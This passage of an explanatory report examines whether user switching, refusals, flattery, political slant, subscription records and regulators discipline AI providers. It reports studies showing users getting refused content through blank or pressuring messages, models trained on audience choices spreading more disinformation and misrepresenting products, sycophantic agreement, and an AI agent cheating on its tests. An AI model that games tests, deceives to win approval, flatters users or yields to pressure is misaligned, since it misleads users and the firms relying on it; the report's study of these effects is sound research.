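| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, extra risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b, without chat training | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, extra risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

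Refusals clearly drove users away in seven of the thirteen cases. In the other six, the interval for the effect includes zero, but only some of these intervals are narrow enough to rule out a sizeable loss. GPT-4o's results differ between the two groups of WildChat users, so the effect of a refusal depends partly on who is asking.

The positive estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo comes from persistent users. Blank messages made up 41 per cent of what they sent after a refusal, and these made the model respond again, often with the content it had just refused. When Kireyev compared only different users with each other, the estimate fell to +1.9 points. Across all thirteen cases, 58 per cent of the non-blank messages after a refusal repeated or reworded the request, and another 20 per cent tried to trick or pressure the model into complying. People who carry on after a refusal are therefore not necessarily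 satisfied.

These figures measure whether someone sends one more message on a free site popular with enthusiasts, which is very different from whether they cancel a subscription. The figures could also be wrong if something unrecorded, such as a message's style, affected both whether the model refused and whether the user continued. But users' votes show a similar pattern. Kireyev cites a study by Pasch of about 50,000 votes between pairs of anonymous models, in which a model normally won 36 per cent of the time, but only 8 per cent when it refused on ethical grounds.

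Neither study separates needless refusals from justified ones, so a company responding to this pressure would have reason to reduce both. But only reducing the needless ones improves alignment.

### How users judge political slant

Political slant is harder to punish, because users have to notice it first. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, without naming the models. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). Stanford's Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, respondents judged almost every model's answer left-leaning. Respondents rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted,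 according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and respondents saw less slant in them. Republicans then reported modestly more interest in using the models. This is a small reward for neutrality, and it reflects what people said rather than what they did. OpenAI had by far the most popular assistant at the time, so any slant that users noticed did not make most of them leave.

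Looking neutral is also different from being accurate. A more balanced answer probably serves users better on a moral question such as whether abortion is wrong. But when the evidence on a factual question favours one party's position, an accurate answer may look slanted, and a company that trained its model to avoid looking slanted would make it less truthful.

People may also judge slant differently when they are talking to the model themselves. Westwood and colleagues' respondents rated answers as observers, whereas Naveed and Fain's participants argued about policy with the assistant. Those participants gave the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction to the version that judged their claims on the merits. Someone could approve of neutrality in general and still dislike an assistant that disputes their opinion.

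A direct test would offer people versions of one model that differ only in political slant and see which they keep using. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* comes close. In its experiment, Democrats and Republicans chose differently among four models, but those models differed in more than politics. If people do sort themselves this way, Hall writes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, the result could be either a healthy market of models with different, well-informed views or a media system controlled by billionaires.

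### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied how training a model on an audience's choices affects its behaviour. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o mini simulated the audiences by playing 20 different people, who each picked the better of two messages.

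The researchers then trained each model to imitate the winning messages. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Another AI model checked the models' messages for falsehoods and other harms before and after training. The table shows the results for the second version.

| Task | Harm | Qwen: wins against its untrained self | Qwen: messages with the harm | Llama: wins against its untrained self | Llama: messages with the harm |
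| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | Misrepresenting the product | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Populist rhetoric | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Encouraging harmful behaviour | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

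Harm rose in nine of these ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't give the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when its source gave the toll as at least 78. El and Zou call this exchange of alignment for competitive success "Moloch's Bargain".

Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of Qwen's posts. On the same task, Llama's posts became more popular, but a smaller share of them contained disinformation.

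It is also unclear how much of the harm the audience rewarded. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training but sold hardly any more of them. El and Zou compared trained models only with untrained ones, so some of the increase in misrepresentation may come from the training itself rather than the audience's choices. A third model, trained on randomly picked messages, would help separate these effects.

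The researchers checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent). This confirms that the training made its pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't show that people like false claims, since nobody told them which claims were false.

The audience in this experiment never finds out about a lie, whereas a real buyer might discover that the case isn't silicone and return it. In Shapiro's model, reputation gives no protection when the chance of discovery is zero, as it is here. The audience is more like a voter reading a campaign statement than a shopper. The audience also isn't the AI company's customer. A campaign that pays for a persuasive model gets what it wants when voters believe a falsehood, so it has no reason to switch provider.

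### What competition has favoured so far

If extra flattery won customers, competing companies should have supplied more of it over time. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this by sending the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but the imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. All of them were less sycophantic than the chatbot with the added instruction. Competition has apparently neither increased nor removed this kind of flattery, as expected from the experiments on users. Most of the messages concerned economic decisions, so flattery in personal advice may have changed differently.

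In the same experiment, talking to GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o raised the share of participants who wanted the same chatbot again by about five percentage points, more than three times the effect of the added sycophancy. A company whose assistant flatters users more or less than they like can therefore probably make up for the lost appeal by releasing a more capable model.

Among the behaviours they can see, users reward competence, warmth and the level of agreement they are used to, and they punish refusals and obvious flattery. These preferences favour alignment when bad advice soon leaves the user worse off, as it did in Conlon and Schwardmann's paid tasks. But they work against alignment when the user was at fault in a quarrel and wants to hear otherwise, or when a refusal would have protected someone else.

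## What payment and usage records show about switching

*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses credit and debit card records from the American payments company Fiserv to study how many people actually stop paying an AI provider, which surveys and short experiments can't show. The records cover 174 million US consumers and 114 billion transactions between January 2021 and April 2026. The researchers identified payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI and followed each anonymous customer over time.

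Someone who pays for ChatGPT with a card outside the data would look like a non-subscriber. Egan and colleagues therefore limited their main analysis to months in which a consumer made at least 20 payments, when the data probably included that person's main card. This left 82 million consumers (Nordqvist 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*).

In April 2026, 2.9 per cent of these consumers paid for at least one of the four services. 2.4 per cent paid OpenAI and 0.5 per cent paid Anthropic, and nearly all subscribers were on plans costing $30 a month or less. Bank records show similar shares. The Bank of America Institute found about 3 per cent of households paying for AI in February (Michigan Public, 2026), and PNC Bank found about 2 per cent. Pew found that 49 per cent of American adults use chatbots, so about one user in seventeen pays with a personal card.

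The card records leave out free users and employer-paid accounts. They may also miss subscriptions bought through Apple's or Google's app stores, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Harvard Study*. The records don't show why people cancel, and those who do may keep using the free version. One of the researchers, Vincent Yao, is a paid consultant to Fiserv but states that the company did not direct the study.

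### New and established subscribers

Egan and colleagues found that between 20 and 45 per cent of new subscribers were still paying the same provider a year later. Most of the figures in this table come from Kitson's *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%* (2026). The one-year figure for xAI comes from 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same research.

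| Provider | Still paying after 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 77% | 65% | 55% | 45% |
| Anthropic | 65% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| xAI | 65% | 50% | 40% | 33% |

Google kept the smallest share of its subscribers after a year, between 20 and 25 per cent depending on the press account. Netflix and Spotify kept nearly 70 per cent.

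In other records, customers seem much more loyal. PNC concluded that AI subscriptions are "getting stickier" and last seven months on average, according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. The data company YipitData used email receipts to follow 40,857 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT but not Claude at the end of 2025. Six months later, 80.4 per cent were still subscribed, according to its *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention*.

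The results differ mostly because the studies followed different people. Egan and colleagues' table follows people from their first payment, and many of them leave at once. Of the OpenAI subscribers who last six months, 82 per cent (45 ÷ 55) stay for another six. That is almost exactly YipitData's figure for people who were already subscribers, although YipitData may miss some cancellations and so overstate retention. PNC's average is also consistent with the table. If we interpolate between the table's figures, the average new OpenAI subscriber pays for a little over seven of their first twelve months.

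Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention* is harder to reconcile with the other figures. In its card data, 89 per cent of ChatGPT's paying customers were still paying after one quarter and 74 per cent after three. Counting by quarter may explain part of the gap, because someone who first pays in March and again in April can count as retained for a quarter after only two payments.

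The rate of leaving in the table could fall over time even if nobody grew more attached to ChatGPT. Suppose that 35 of every 100 new subscribers are only trying it out, and that half of those left in this group leave each month. The other 65 are regular users, of whom 3 per cent leave each month. Then 81 of the 100 are left after one month, 64 after three, 55 after six and 45 after twelve, which is close to OpenAI's real record. In this example, the rate of leaving drops only because the people trying it out have gone.

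An established subscriber is worth more to OpenAI than a new one. If she pays $20 a month and people like her keep leaving at about 3 per cent a month, OpenAI can expect roughly $600 in future payments from her, compared with about $420 from someone making a first payment. A scandal that drives away established subscribers therefore costs more per cancellation than one that puts off newcomers. But managers could easily mistake an extra 1 per cent leaving for normal turnover, since 3 per cent of established subscribers and almost a quarter of new ones leave in an ordinary month.

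### What sets off a switch

Egan and colleagues found that switching rises around major model releases. When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a better model, the share of its rival's customers who move to it rises by about 25 per cent that month, and the increase is still 23 per cent the month after, according to Kitson. These increases are relative to the usual switching rate, so if 4 in every 1,000 customers would have switched in an ordinary month, about 5 in 1,000 do so in the month of a release.

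The number of paying Anthropic customers tripled between January and April 2026. Anthropic released Claude 4.6 in February, but the ChatGPT boycott also took place in this period, so the growth can't all be attributed to the new model.

A provider that spends two extra months testing a better model before releasing it gains these customers two months later. This kind of switching rewards early release, and Askell and colleagues feared that such pressure would lead companies to test less.

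Egan and colleagues found that paying for two providers at once is common among subscribers, but less so now that each provider's models can do more. YipitData's panel suggests that this is partly because some people use a second subscription as a trial before leaving their first provider. At the end of 2025, about 6 per cent of the panel's ChatGPT subscribers also paid for Claude. Six months later, about two-thirds of these 2,439 people still paid for both, but 24.7 per cent had kept only Claude and 5.0 per cent only ChatGPT. The receipts don't show whether those who dropped ChatGPT preferred Claude's answers or objected to OpenAI's conduct.

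### How attached people are to one provider

Someone who pays for both ChatGPT and Claude may do so because the two work well together, or because she is so keen on AI that she buys everything. To separate these explanations, Egan and colleagues built a structural model, which assumes a rule for how people choose and then finds the preferences that best fit their purchases. It builds on a 2007 model by the economist Matthew Gentzkow. In models of this kind, the value of having two services is:

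value of both = value of ChatGPT alone + value of Claude alone + Γ

Γ is positive if each service makes the other more useful, and negative if they serve the same purpose. Records that follow the same people over time help estimate Γ. If improvements to Claude lead its new subscribers to drop ChatGPT, the two are substitutes, even if many enthusiasts pay for both.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ChatGPT is worth $25 a month to a subscriber and Claude is worth $24, and each costs $20. If Γ is zero, she buys both and comes out $9 ahead. If Γ is −$20 because the two overlap heavily, adding Claude gives her only $4 more value for another $20, so she buys ChatGPT alone.

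Egan and colleagues found that consumers differ greatly in how much they value AI but much less in which provider they prefer, and that they increasingly treat the services as substitutes. 凤凰网 reports a correlation of 0.89 between people's tastes for OpenAI and for Anthropic, where 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together.

Weak attachment to providers makes the threat of leaving credible. The subscriber in the example is only $1 a month better off with ChatGPT than with Claude, so she would switch over any objection to OpenAI that outweighed that $1. But she would also switch if Claude became $2 cheaper or slightly better at her work, and the next good version of ChatGPT could bring her back. This suggests that most switching follows quality and price, which change every few months. A company watching its subscriber numbers will therefore learn a lot about how its models compare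 with its rivals' but little about what customers think of its conduct.

Customers can also leave easily only while the services are similar. Egan and colleagues point out that if one provider offered quality its rivals couldn't match, customers' sensitivity to quality would give that provider market power. People who objected to its conduct would then have to use a noticeably worse assistant or none.

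Many people could go without AI chatbots. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) used choice experiments to estimate how much Americans would need to be paid to give them up for a month. The median was $11.40 in March 2026, up from $3.40 in July 2025. The mean in March 2026 was $124.50, because some people would demand far more than the median. The median user values a month of access to all chatbots at less than the price of one standard subscription, but those who depend most on AI would lose a lot by boycotting every provider.

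### How much price matters

Egan and colleagues estimate a price elasticity of about −4.6, according to 凤凰网, so a provider that raises its price by 1 per cent loses about 4.6 per cent of its customers.

Press reports multiply this by ten and conclude that a 10 per cent rise would cut demand by 46 per cent. That assumes that demand falls in a straight line. The same reasoning implies that a 25 per cent rise would cost the provider 115 per cent of its customers, which is impossible. If the elasticity itself stays constant, each further rise acts on a smaller group of customers:

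demand after a 10% rise = 1.10^−4.6 = 0.645 of the original

The provider then loses about 35 per cent. We don't know which curve is more accurate for a rise of that size, but even a 35 per cent loss is a strong response.

This helps resolve the conflict between the two surveys described earlier. On the constant-elasticity curve, a provider that raised its price by 25 per cent would lose 64 per cent of its subscribers. That is close to the share of ChatGPT subscribers who told Awan and colleagues they would leave, and far above the loss of about 10 per cent implied by Zou's choice experiment. People who pay for AI therefore seem far more sensitive to price than Zou's respondents were to hypothetical prices, so her dollar values for privacy are probably too high.

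The estimate is limited because it comes from a model rather than from observed responses to a large price rise. Most subscribers pay about $20, so the data may contain few price differences on which to base an estimate. It also describes services as they were up to April 2026.

The more readily customers leave over price, the thinner a provider's margin and the less it loses when a customer leaves for any other reason. In standard pricing theory, a firm that maximizes today's profit sets a price at which its margin, as a share of the price, equals 1 divided by the size of the elasticity. An elasticity of −4.6 gives a margin of 22 per cent, or about $4.35 on a $20 plan, though AI companies may accept less for now to grow. In Shapiro's model, this margin gives a provider a reason to fix faults that customers rarely discover, so a thinner margin weakens that incentive.

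### Business customers

Businesses usually connect their software to a model and pay by the amount of text the model processes. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied this market in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They used public data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives app developers access to hundreds of models through one connection, and Microsoft's records of which models firms ran on its Azure cloud.

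Developers on OpenRouter can easily change models, and they do. The ten most popular models in December 2025 handled about 60 per cent of the text on the site that month. They had handled about 30 per cent in September and nothing in February, when none of them had been released. Anthropic's share peaked at 50 per cent early in the year, before Google overtook it.

Much of this switching was between models from the same provider, however. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model grew, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were hardly affected. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a large share within a week, helped by a coding app that offered it free, but use of the leading rivals continued on its earlier trend. Developers seem to see larger differences between providers than ordinary consumers do, perhaps because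 they notice which model suits a particular job. Demirer and colleagues compared usage before and after each release, so another event in the same weeks could have distorted the results.

On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25 to 50 per cent between mid-2023 and mid-2025. But most of these firms sent over 90 per cent of their work to a single model, which suggests they were experimenting with the others. Azure mainly offered OpenAI's closed models at the time, so many of these firms may have used models from only one provider.

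Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-weight model and found that a host charging 1 per cent more handled about 1.1 per cent less text. That is a price elasticity of about −1.1, much weaker than the consumer figure. However, it measures daily changes in usage rather than cancelled subscriptions, and OpenRouter's software sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that businesses care less about price than consumers do.

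Businesses care about more than price. Open-weight models cost about 87 per cent less than closed ones with similar test scores, yet their share of OpenRouter's traffic rose from 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August, then fell back to 25 per cent in December. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the tests may miss real differences in ability, or that customers may worry about privacy, support or an unfamiliar brand. If distrust of the supplier is part of the reason, some businesses are paying several times as much for a provider they trust. The hosts also differ in nationality and data policy, but the researchers did not estimate how either affects demand.

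### Launches that brought in new users

A provider can lose customers to a rival and still grow. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) compares worldwide use of seven assistants' mobile apps in the 30 days before and after each of 15 major launches, using Sensor Tower data from May 2023 to December 2025. The total number of daily users grew after every launch, by an average of 13.7 per cent. ChatGPT's user base also grew when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, as did Claude's when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025.

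The launches did not necessarily cause this growth. The market tripled during the study, growing by nearly 4 per cent in an average month, so some growth would have followed any date. Cohen and colleagues also warn that some of the 30-day periods overlap, which counts the same growth twice, and that press coverage may have attracted users on its own.

These results are compatible with the card records. Egan and colleagues observed paying Americans, some of whom moved to whichever company had just released a better model, while Cohen and colleagues counted everyone with the app, most of whom don't pay. A company can lose subscribers to a rival's launch in the same month that the publicity brings it even more new users.

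During Cohen and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's share of daily app users fell from 89 to about 79 per cent, but its number of daily users rose from 122 million to 392 million. Growth like this can also hide the users a company loses over a scandal. As growth slows, companies will find it harder to replace the users who leave.

### What makes leaving difficult

The card records suggest that switching is easy, at least for new subscribers, but Cohen and colleagues think it may become harder as assistants store more about their users. The translator in Berlin may have spent a year teaching ChatGPT how each client wants technical terms translated, and would have to start again with Mistral's assistant. Habit also makes switching harder. In December 2025, 43.5 per cent of the ChatGPT app's monthly users opened it on a typical day, compared with 19.5 per cent for Claude and 17 per cent for Gemini.

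A user who switches assistants can take some of her history with her. ChatGPT lets users download their conversations. Anthropic lets users import memories into Claude by asking their old assistant to list what it has stored about them and pasting in the answer. The import takes minutes and removes much of the work of switching for someone whose assistant mainly knows her job and preferred style. It doesn't transfer connected accounts, shared projects or automated tasks.

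The translator also has a right under Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to obtain the personal data she has provided to a company in a machine-readable form and pass it to another company. Regulators' guidance extends this to data the company observed, such as a search history, but not to conclusions it drew. She can therefore ask OpenAI for what she wrote to ChatGPT, but OpenAI could argue that the right doesn't cover any profile ChatGPT inferred from it. The right makes leaving easier, but the law doesn't require Mistral to build a tool that can use the file, so her new assistant may have less information about her than ChatGPT did.

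Bundling ties an assistant to products that people are less willing to give up. At the start of 2026, Google began connecting Gemini to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search (Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). Someone who switches to Claude loses the connections they rely on, even if the two assistants are equally good. But these connections had not yet made Google's subscribers loyal, since Google had the lowest retention of the four providers in the card data. That data ended a few months after the rollout began.

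Employees often can't choose their AI provider. If a firm pays for ChatGPT, its staff can't cancel the contract, and the firm usually controls the work files and conversations, so import tools and the right to personal data do little to help them switch. Lisa cites a survey in which the median business software company kept 91 per cent of its existing subscription revenue over a year. AI contracts may prove less durable, but a company deciding whether to replace an assistant has to consider retraining and security as well as its employees' opinions of the provider.

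People also keep paying because they forget or put off cancelling. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney estimated in *Selling Subscriptions* (2025) that this inertia roughly doubles subscription sellers' revenue on average. Some customers who disapprove of an AI provider's conduct probably keep paying for this reason, and the provider cannot distinguish them from satisfied customers.

### How much consumers can hurt each company

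Consumer subscriptions brought in about 75 per cent of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and 60 per cent at the beginning of 2026, according to estimates cited by Egan and colleagues. For Anthropic, the share was about 20 per cent. If each company lost a tenth of its consumer revenue, total revenue would fall by 6 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Anthropic. Consumers would have to cut their spending with Anthropic by 30 per cent to reduce its total revenue by 6 per cent.

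Egan and colleagues note that AI companies generally don't train on business customers' data, so consumer conversations may be especially important for improving future models. When a consumer leaves, whether a subscriber or a free user, the company loses their future conversations as well as any subscription payments.

Anthropic has more to fear from business customers than from consumers, and businesses may have different complaints. A software firm whose products break because an AI agent cheated on its tests has a reason to look for the fault and engineers who can find it. Businesses therefore have a better chance than consumers of punishing a provider for some hidden model flaws, though they have less reason to do so when a flaw harms only people outside the business.

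Google is the least exposed to users leaving its AI app. Cohen and colleagues estimate that the Gemini app earned $0.0018 per daily user per day in December 2025, or about 66 cents a year, compared with about $9 a year for ChatGPT and $28 for Claude. If all of its roughly 60 million daily users had left, Google would have lost about $40 million a year in app revenue, or about 0.01 per cent of its $350 billion revenue in 2024. Their departure could also reduce Google's advertising revenue, which is most of its income, because people who take their questions to another assistant see fewer of its search advertisements. But a boycott of Gemini that left people's use of Google Search unchanged would barely affect Google's income.

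## Choosing a provider by its country: what people and institutions did

The card records cover only four American companies, so they can't show whether someone who drops ChatGPT switches to a French or Chinese assistant. Determining whether people choose a provider by its country therefore requires other evidence, such as downloads, web traffic, public contracts and regulators' decisions. Most of this evidence concerns DeepSeek, which released its R1 model on 20 January 2025.

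### Millions tried a Chinese assistant

Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, found that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, a leading reasoning model at the time, on mathematics and science tests. DeepSeek's chatbot was also free. It became the most downloaded app in Apple's store in more than 156 countries and had about 97 million monthly users by April, according to Backlinko's *DeepSeek AI Usage Stats*. In South Korea, about 1.2 million smartphone users opened it in the fourth week of January (Associated Press, *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*), making it the country's second most popular assistant after ChatGPT.

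DeepSeek's Chinese origin didn't stop people from trying its app, although most Europeans say in polls that they distrust Chinese companies with their data. Trying a free app is a weak test of that distrust, since a wary user can avoid typing anything private. Because the app is free, DeepSeek also loses no revenue when users leave, which limits the pressure they can put on it.

### How regulators changed DeepSeek's conduct

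South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, announced an investigation into DeepSeek on 7 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*. DeepSeek admitted that it had not fully considered Korean law and stopped new downloads that month. Its website stayed open, according to GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*, so people could still use the service.

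The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to at least three companies in China and one in the United States, without clear consent or any mention in its privacy policy. DeepSeek sent what users typed to one of the Chinese companies, Volcano, a cloud firm linked to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped doing this on 10 April, according to CADE's *Privacy violations*. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reported that the commission told DeepSeek to delete what Volcano already had, appoint a representative in Korea and improve its security.

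The app returned to Korean stores on 28 April. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* lists what DeepSeek had changed:

- It published a Korean privacy policy with a supplement on Korean law.
- It disclosed the four foreign companies that receive users' data and let users refuse the transfer.
- It let users delete what they had typed and keep it out of training.
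- It stated that it does not serve children under 14.

The commission had not yet been able to verify that Volcano had deleted the earlier messages. It closed the case in November.

On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German app stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the EU's conditions for such transfers. Those conditions require either an EU decision that the receiving country protects data adequately, which China does not have, or safeguards that achieve the same level of protection. DeepSeek did none of the three, so on 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

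The notice obliged Apple and Google to review the app but left the decision to them. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this makes app stores judge complicated privacy disputes, and that an app could become "illegal" in one EU country while staying lawful in another.

DeepSeek could meet most of the Korean regulator's requests by writing a policy and adding some settings, and it went on sending data to China. Kamp wanted German users' data to be as safe from the Chinese authorities as it would be in Europe, but DeepSeek cannot change Chinese law. The Berlin translator had a similar complaint about OpenAI and the CLOUD Act.

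OpenAI, an American provider, had already responded to a regulator much as DeepSeek later did in Korea. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a form that let Europeans object to training on their data.

In both cases a company changed its conduct while it was losing access to customers, but those customers hadn't chosen to leave, and many probably wanted to keep using the product. A regulator that can close a market doesn't need the first three links in the chain of market discipline, in which users notice a problem, care about it and give something up. These cases are therefore good evidence that the threat of losing a market can change data policies, but they offer little evidence that consumers can make that threat themselves.

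### Use after the restrictions

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share in each country in the second half of 2025. The share was highest in China (89 per cent), Belarus (56), Cuba (49) and Russia (43), and low in Europe and North America. DeepSeek use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions.

The figure for China cannot mean that nine in ten Chinese AI users chose DeepSeek. *AI App月报* (杜 and 罗, 2026) put ByteDance's assistant Doubao at 529 million monthly users in China in July 2026 and DeepSeek at 139 million. Microsoft bases its estimates on data collected by its own products, which may miss much of what people do on Chinese phones. Microsoft is also one of OpenAI's largest investors.

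The broad pattern is more believable, and it mostly reflects which services people could get. American services restrict access in Russia, Cuba and Belarus, and many users in poorer countries can't easily pay for a subscription. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's share also tended to be high where it was the default chatbot on phones made by Chinese companies such as Huawei. If someone in Russia uses DeepSeek because OpenAI isn't available there, that choice doesn't show a preference between Chinese and American law.

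Use of DeepSeek's app was low both in countries that had restricted it and in countries that hadn't. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) records that Italy banned the app nationally while the country's privacy regulator investigated. Americans could still use it privately, but few did. Microsoft also found minimal use in Israel and South Korea, which it attributes to established alternatives that met local needs.

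South Koreans may have left DeepSeek because ChatGPT became more appealing, rather than to punish DeepSeek for a privacy scandal. DeepSeek went from second place to minimal use within a year, even though downloads had resumed. Over the same period, ChatGPT improved sharply in Korean. In April 2025, the month DeepSeek returned, ChatGPT's cartoon-style images spread across Korean social media and brought it many new users. South Korea now has the second largest number of paying ChatGPT subscribers, after the US.

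DeepSeek also lost users in China, where it faced no such scandal. KrASIA's *DeepSeek chatbot loses ground in China* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's downloads there fell by 72 per cent and its users by 9 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, as consumers moved to Doubao and to apps for study and work. In July 2026 it lost another 15.9 per cent of its Chinese users, while Kimi, an assistant from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gained 62 per cent after the release of its K3 model. Because use can change this much for ordinary commercial reasons, researchers would need to compare similar countries before attributing a fall in use to a privacy ruling.

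### Chinese models on other people's computers

Companies can run DeepSeek's model on their own servers, just as the Canadian runs it at home. Taboga points out that this complicates rules aimed at providers, because banning DeepSeek's service protects users' data but banning its model may not.

*R1dacted* (2025) tested whether running a model outside China removes its censorship. The researchers collected 10,030 prompts that R1 tended to censor and sent them to another DeepSeek model, V3, running on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They reported that V3 censored in similar ways but significantly less often. Some answers praised China in stock phrases without addressing the question, and most of the outright refusals concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre. DeepSeek's website filters could not have caused the censorship on Azure, so it must come mainly from the model's training. The comparison between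 the two models is less reliable because the researchers chose prompts that R1 tended to censor, which would make almost any other model look more open.

Outsiders can also retrain an open-weight model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided. This gives users a remedy that doesn't depend on DeepSeek. It may weaken the pressure on DeepSeek, since the people who care most about censorship can fix their own copy instead of complaining or leaving.

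Businesses have quickly adopted open-weight models. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64 per cent of the text on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, in the week R1 came out. A year later they still handled 62 per cent. By late July 2026 their share was 23 per cent, although the amount of text they handled had grown nearly fortyfold since R1's release. The other 77 per cent includes open-weight models from American companies, so it does not measure Chinese models' share.

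Cost seems to explain much of this. The American startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. One developer estimated that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. A customer that switches for savings this large will tolerate many faults, including bad answers on topics its software never handles, such as Tiananmen.

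### European assistants at home

Few European households seem to have moved to a European assistant, although they could have. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025) studied traffic to 60 AI websites for the World Bank and found that Le Chat, Mistral's assistant, got 69 per cent of its visits from Europe. That figure doesn't measure how many Europeans use Le Chat.

Mistral's absolute numbers are small. Its website had about 10.8 million desktop visits in March 2026, according to Panto's *Mistral AI Statistics*, while ChatGPT had 4.5 billion visits in April 2025. Even if counting phone visits tripled Mistral's figure, it would be less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's from a year earlier. Le Chat's app reached a million downloads in its first 14 days, and Panto also repeats Mistral's statement that it has fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Services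 Act imposes extra duties on platforms above that threshold, so the statement doesn't show how far below it Mistral is.

Liu, Huang and Wang attribute the preference for local tools mainly to language and culture. A Parisian may choose Le Chat because it writes better French, a French newspaper recommended it, or she distrusts American law, and web traffic data doesn't show which.

Mistral's revenue rose faster than one would expect from its web traffic. In May 2025 its chief executive said revenue had tripled in 100 days, with demand coming particularly from outside the US (Reuters, *French startup Mistral launches chatbot for companies, triples revenue in 100 days*, 2025). Those 100 days began in late January, a week after Donald Trump returned to office, which fits a political explanation. But they also included the February launch of a new version of Le Chat, and revenue is easier to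 triple from a small base.

There is less evidence of how much people use two Swiss projects, Lumo and Apertus. Proton, a company best known for encrypted email, launched the assistant Lumo in July 2025 and stores conversations so that Proton itself can't read them. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model, in September 2025, along with details of its training data. Neither is among the seven assistants in Momentic's traffic list. Download counts would be a poor measure of Apertus's use, since one download can serve a whole company and another can go unused.

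At launch, Lumo ran on open-weight models from other developers, including Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Someone who left ChatGPT for Lumo to escape American access to her data had good reason to expect an improvement, but she might still be using a model that Americans had trained.

### Governments and companies as buyers

Institutions have chosen AI providers by country far more openly than households have. Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar rule for state administration in July, according to Taboga. The US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek, and ClickOrlando reports that Microsoft banned its employees from using it.

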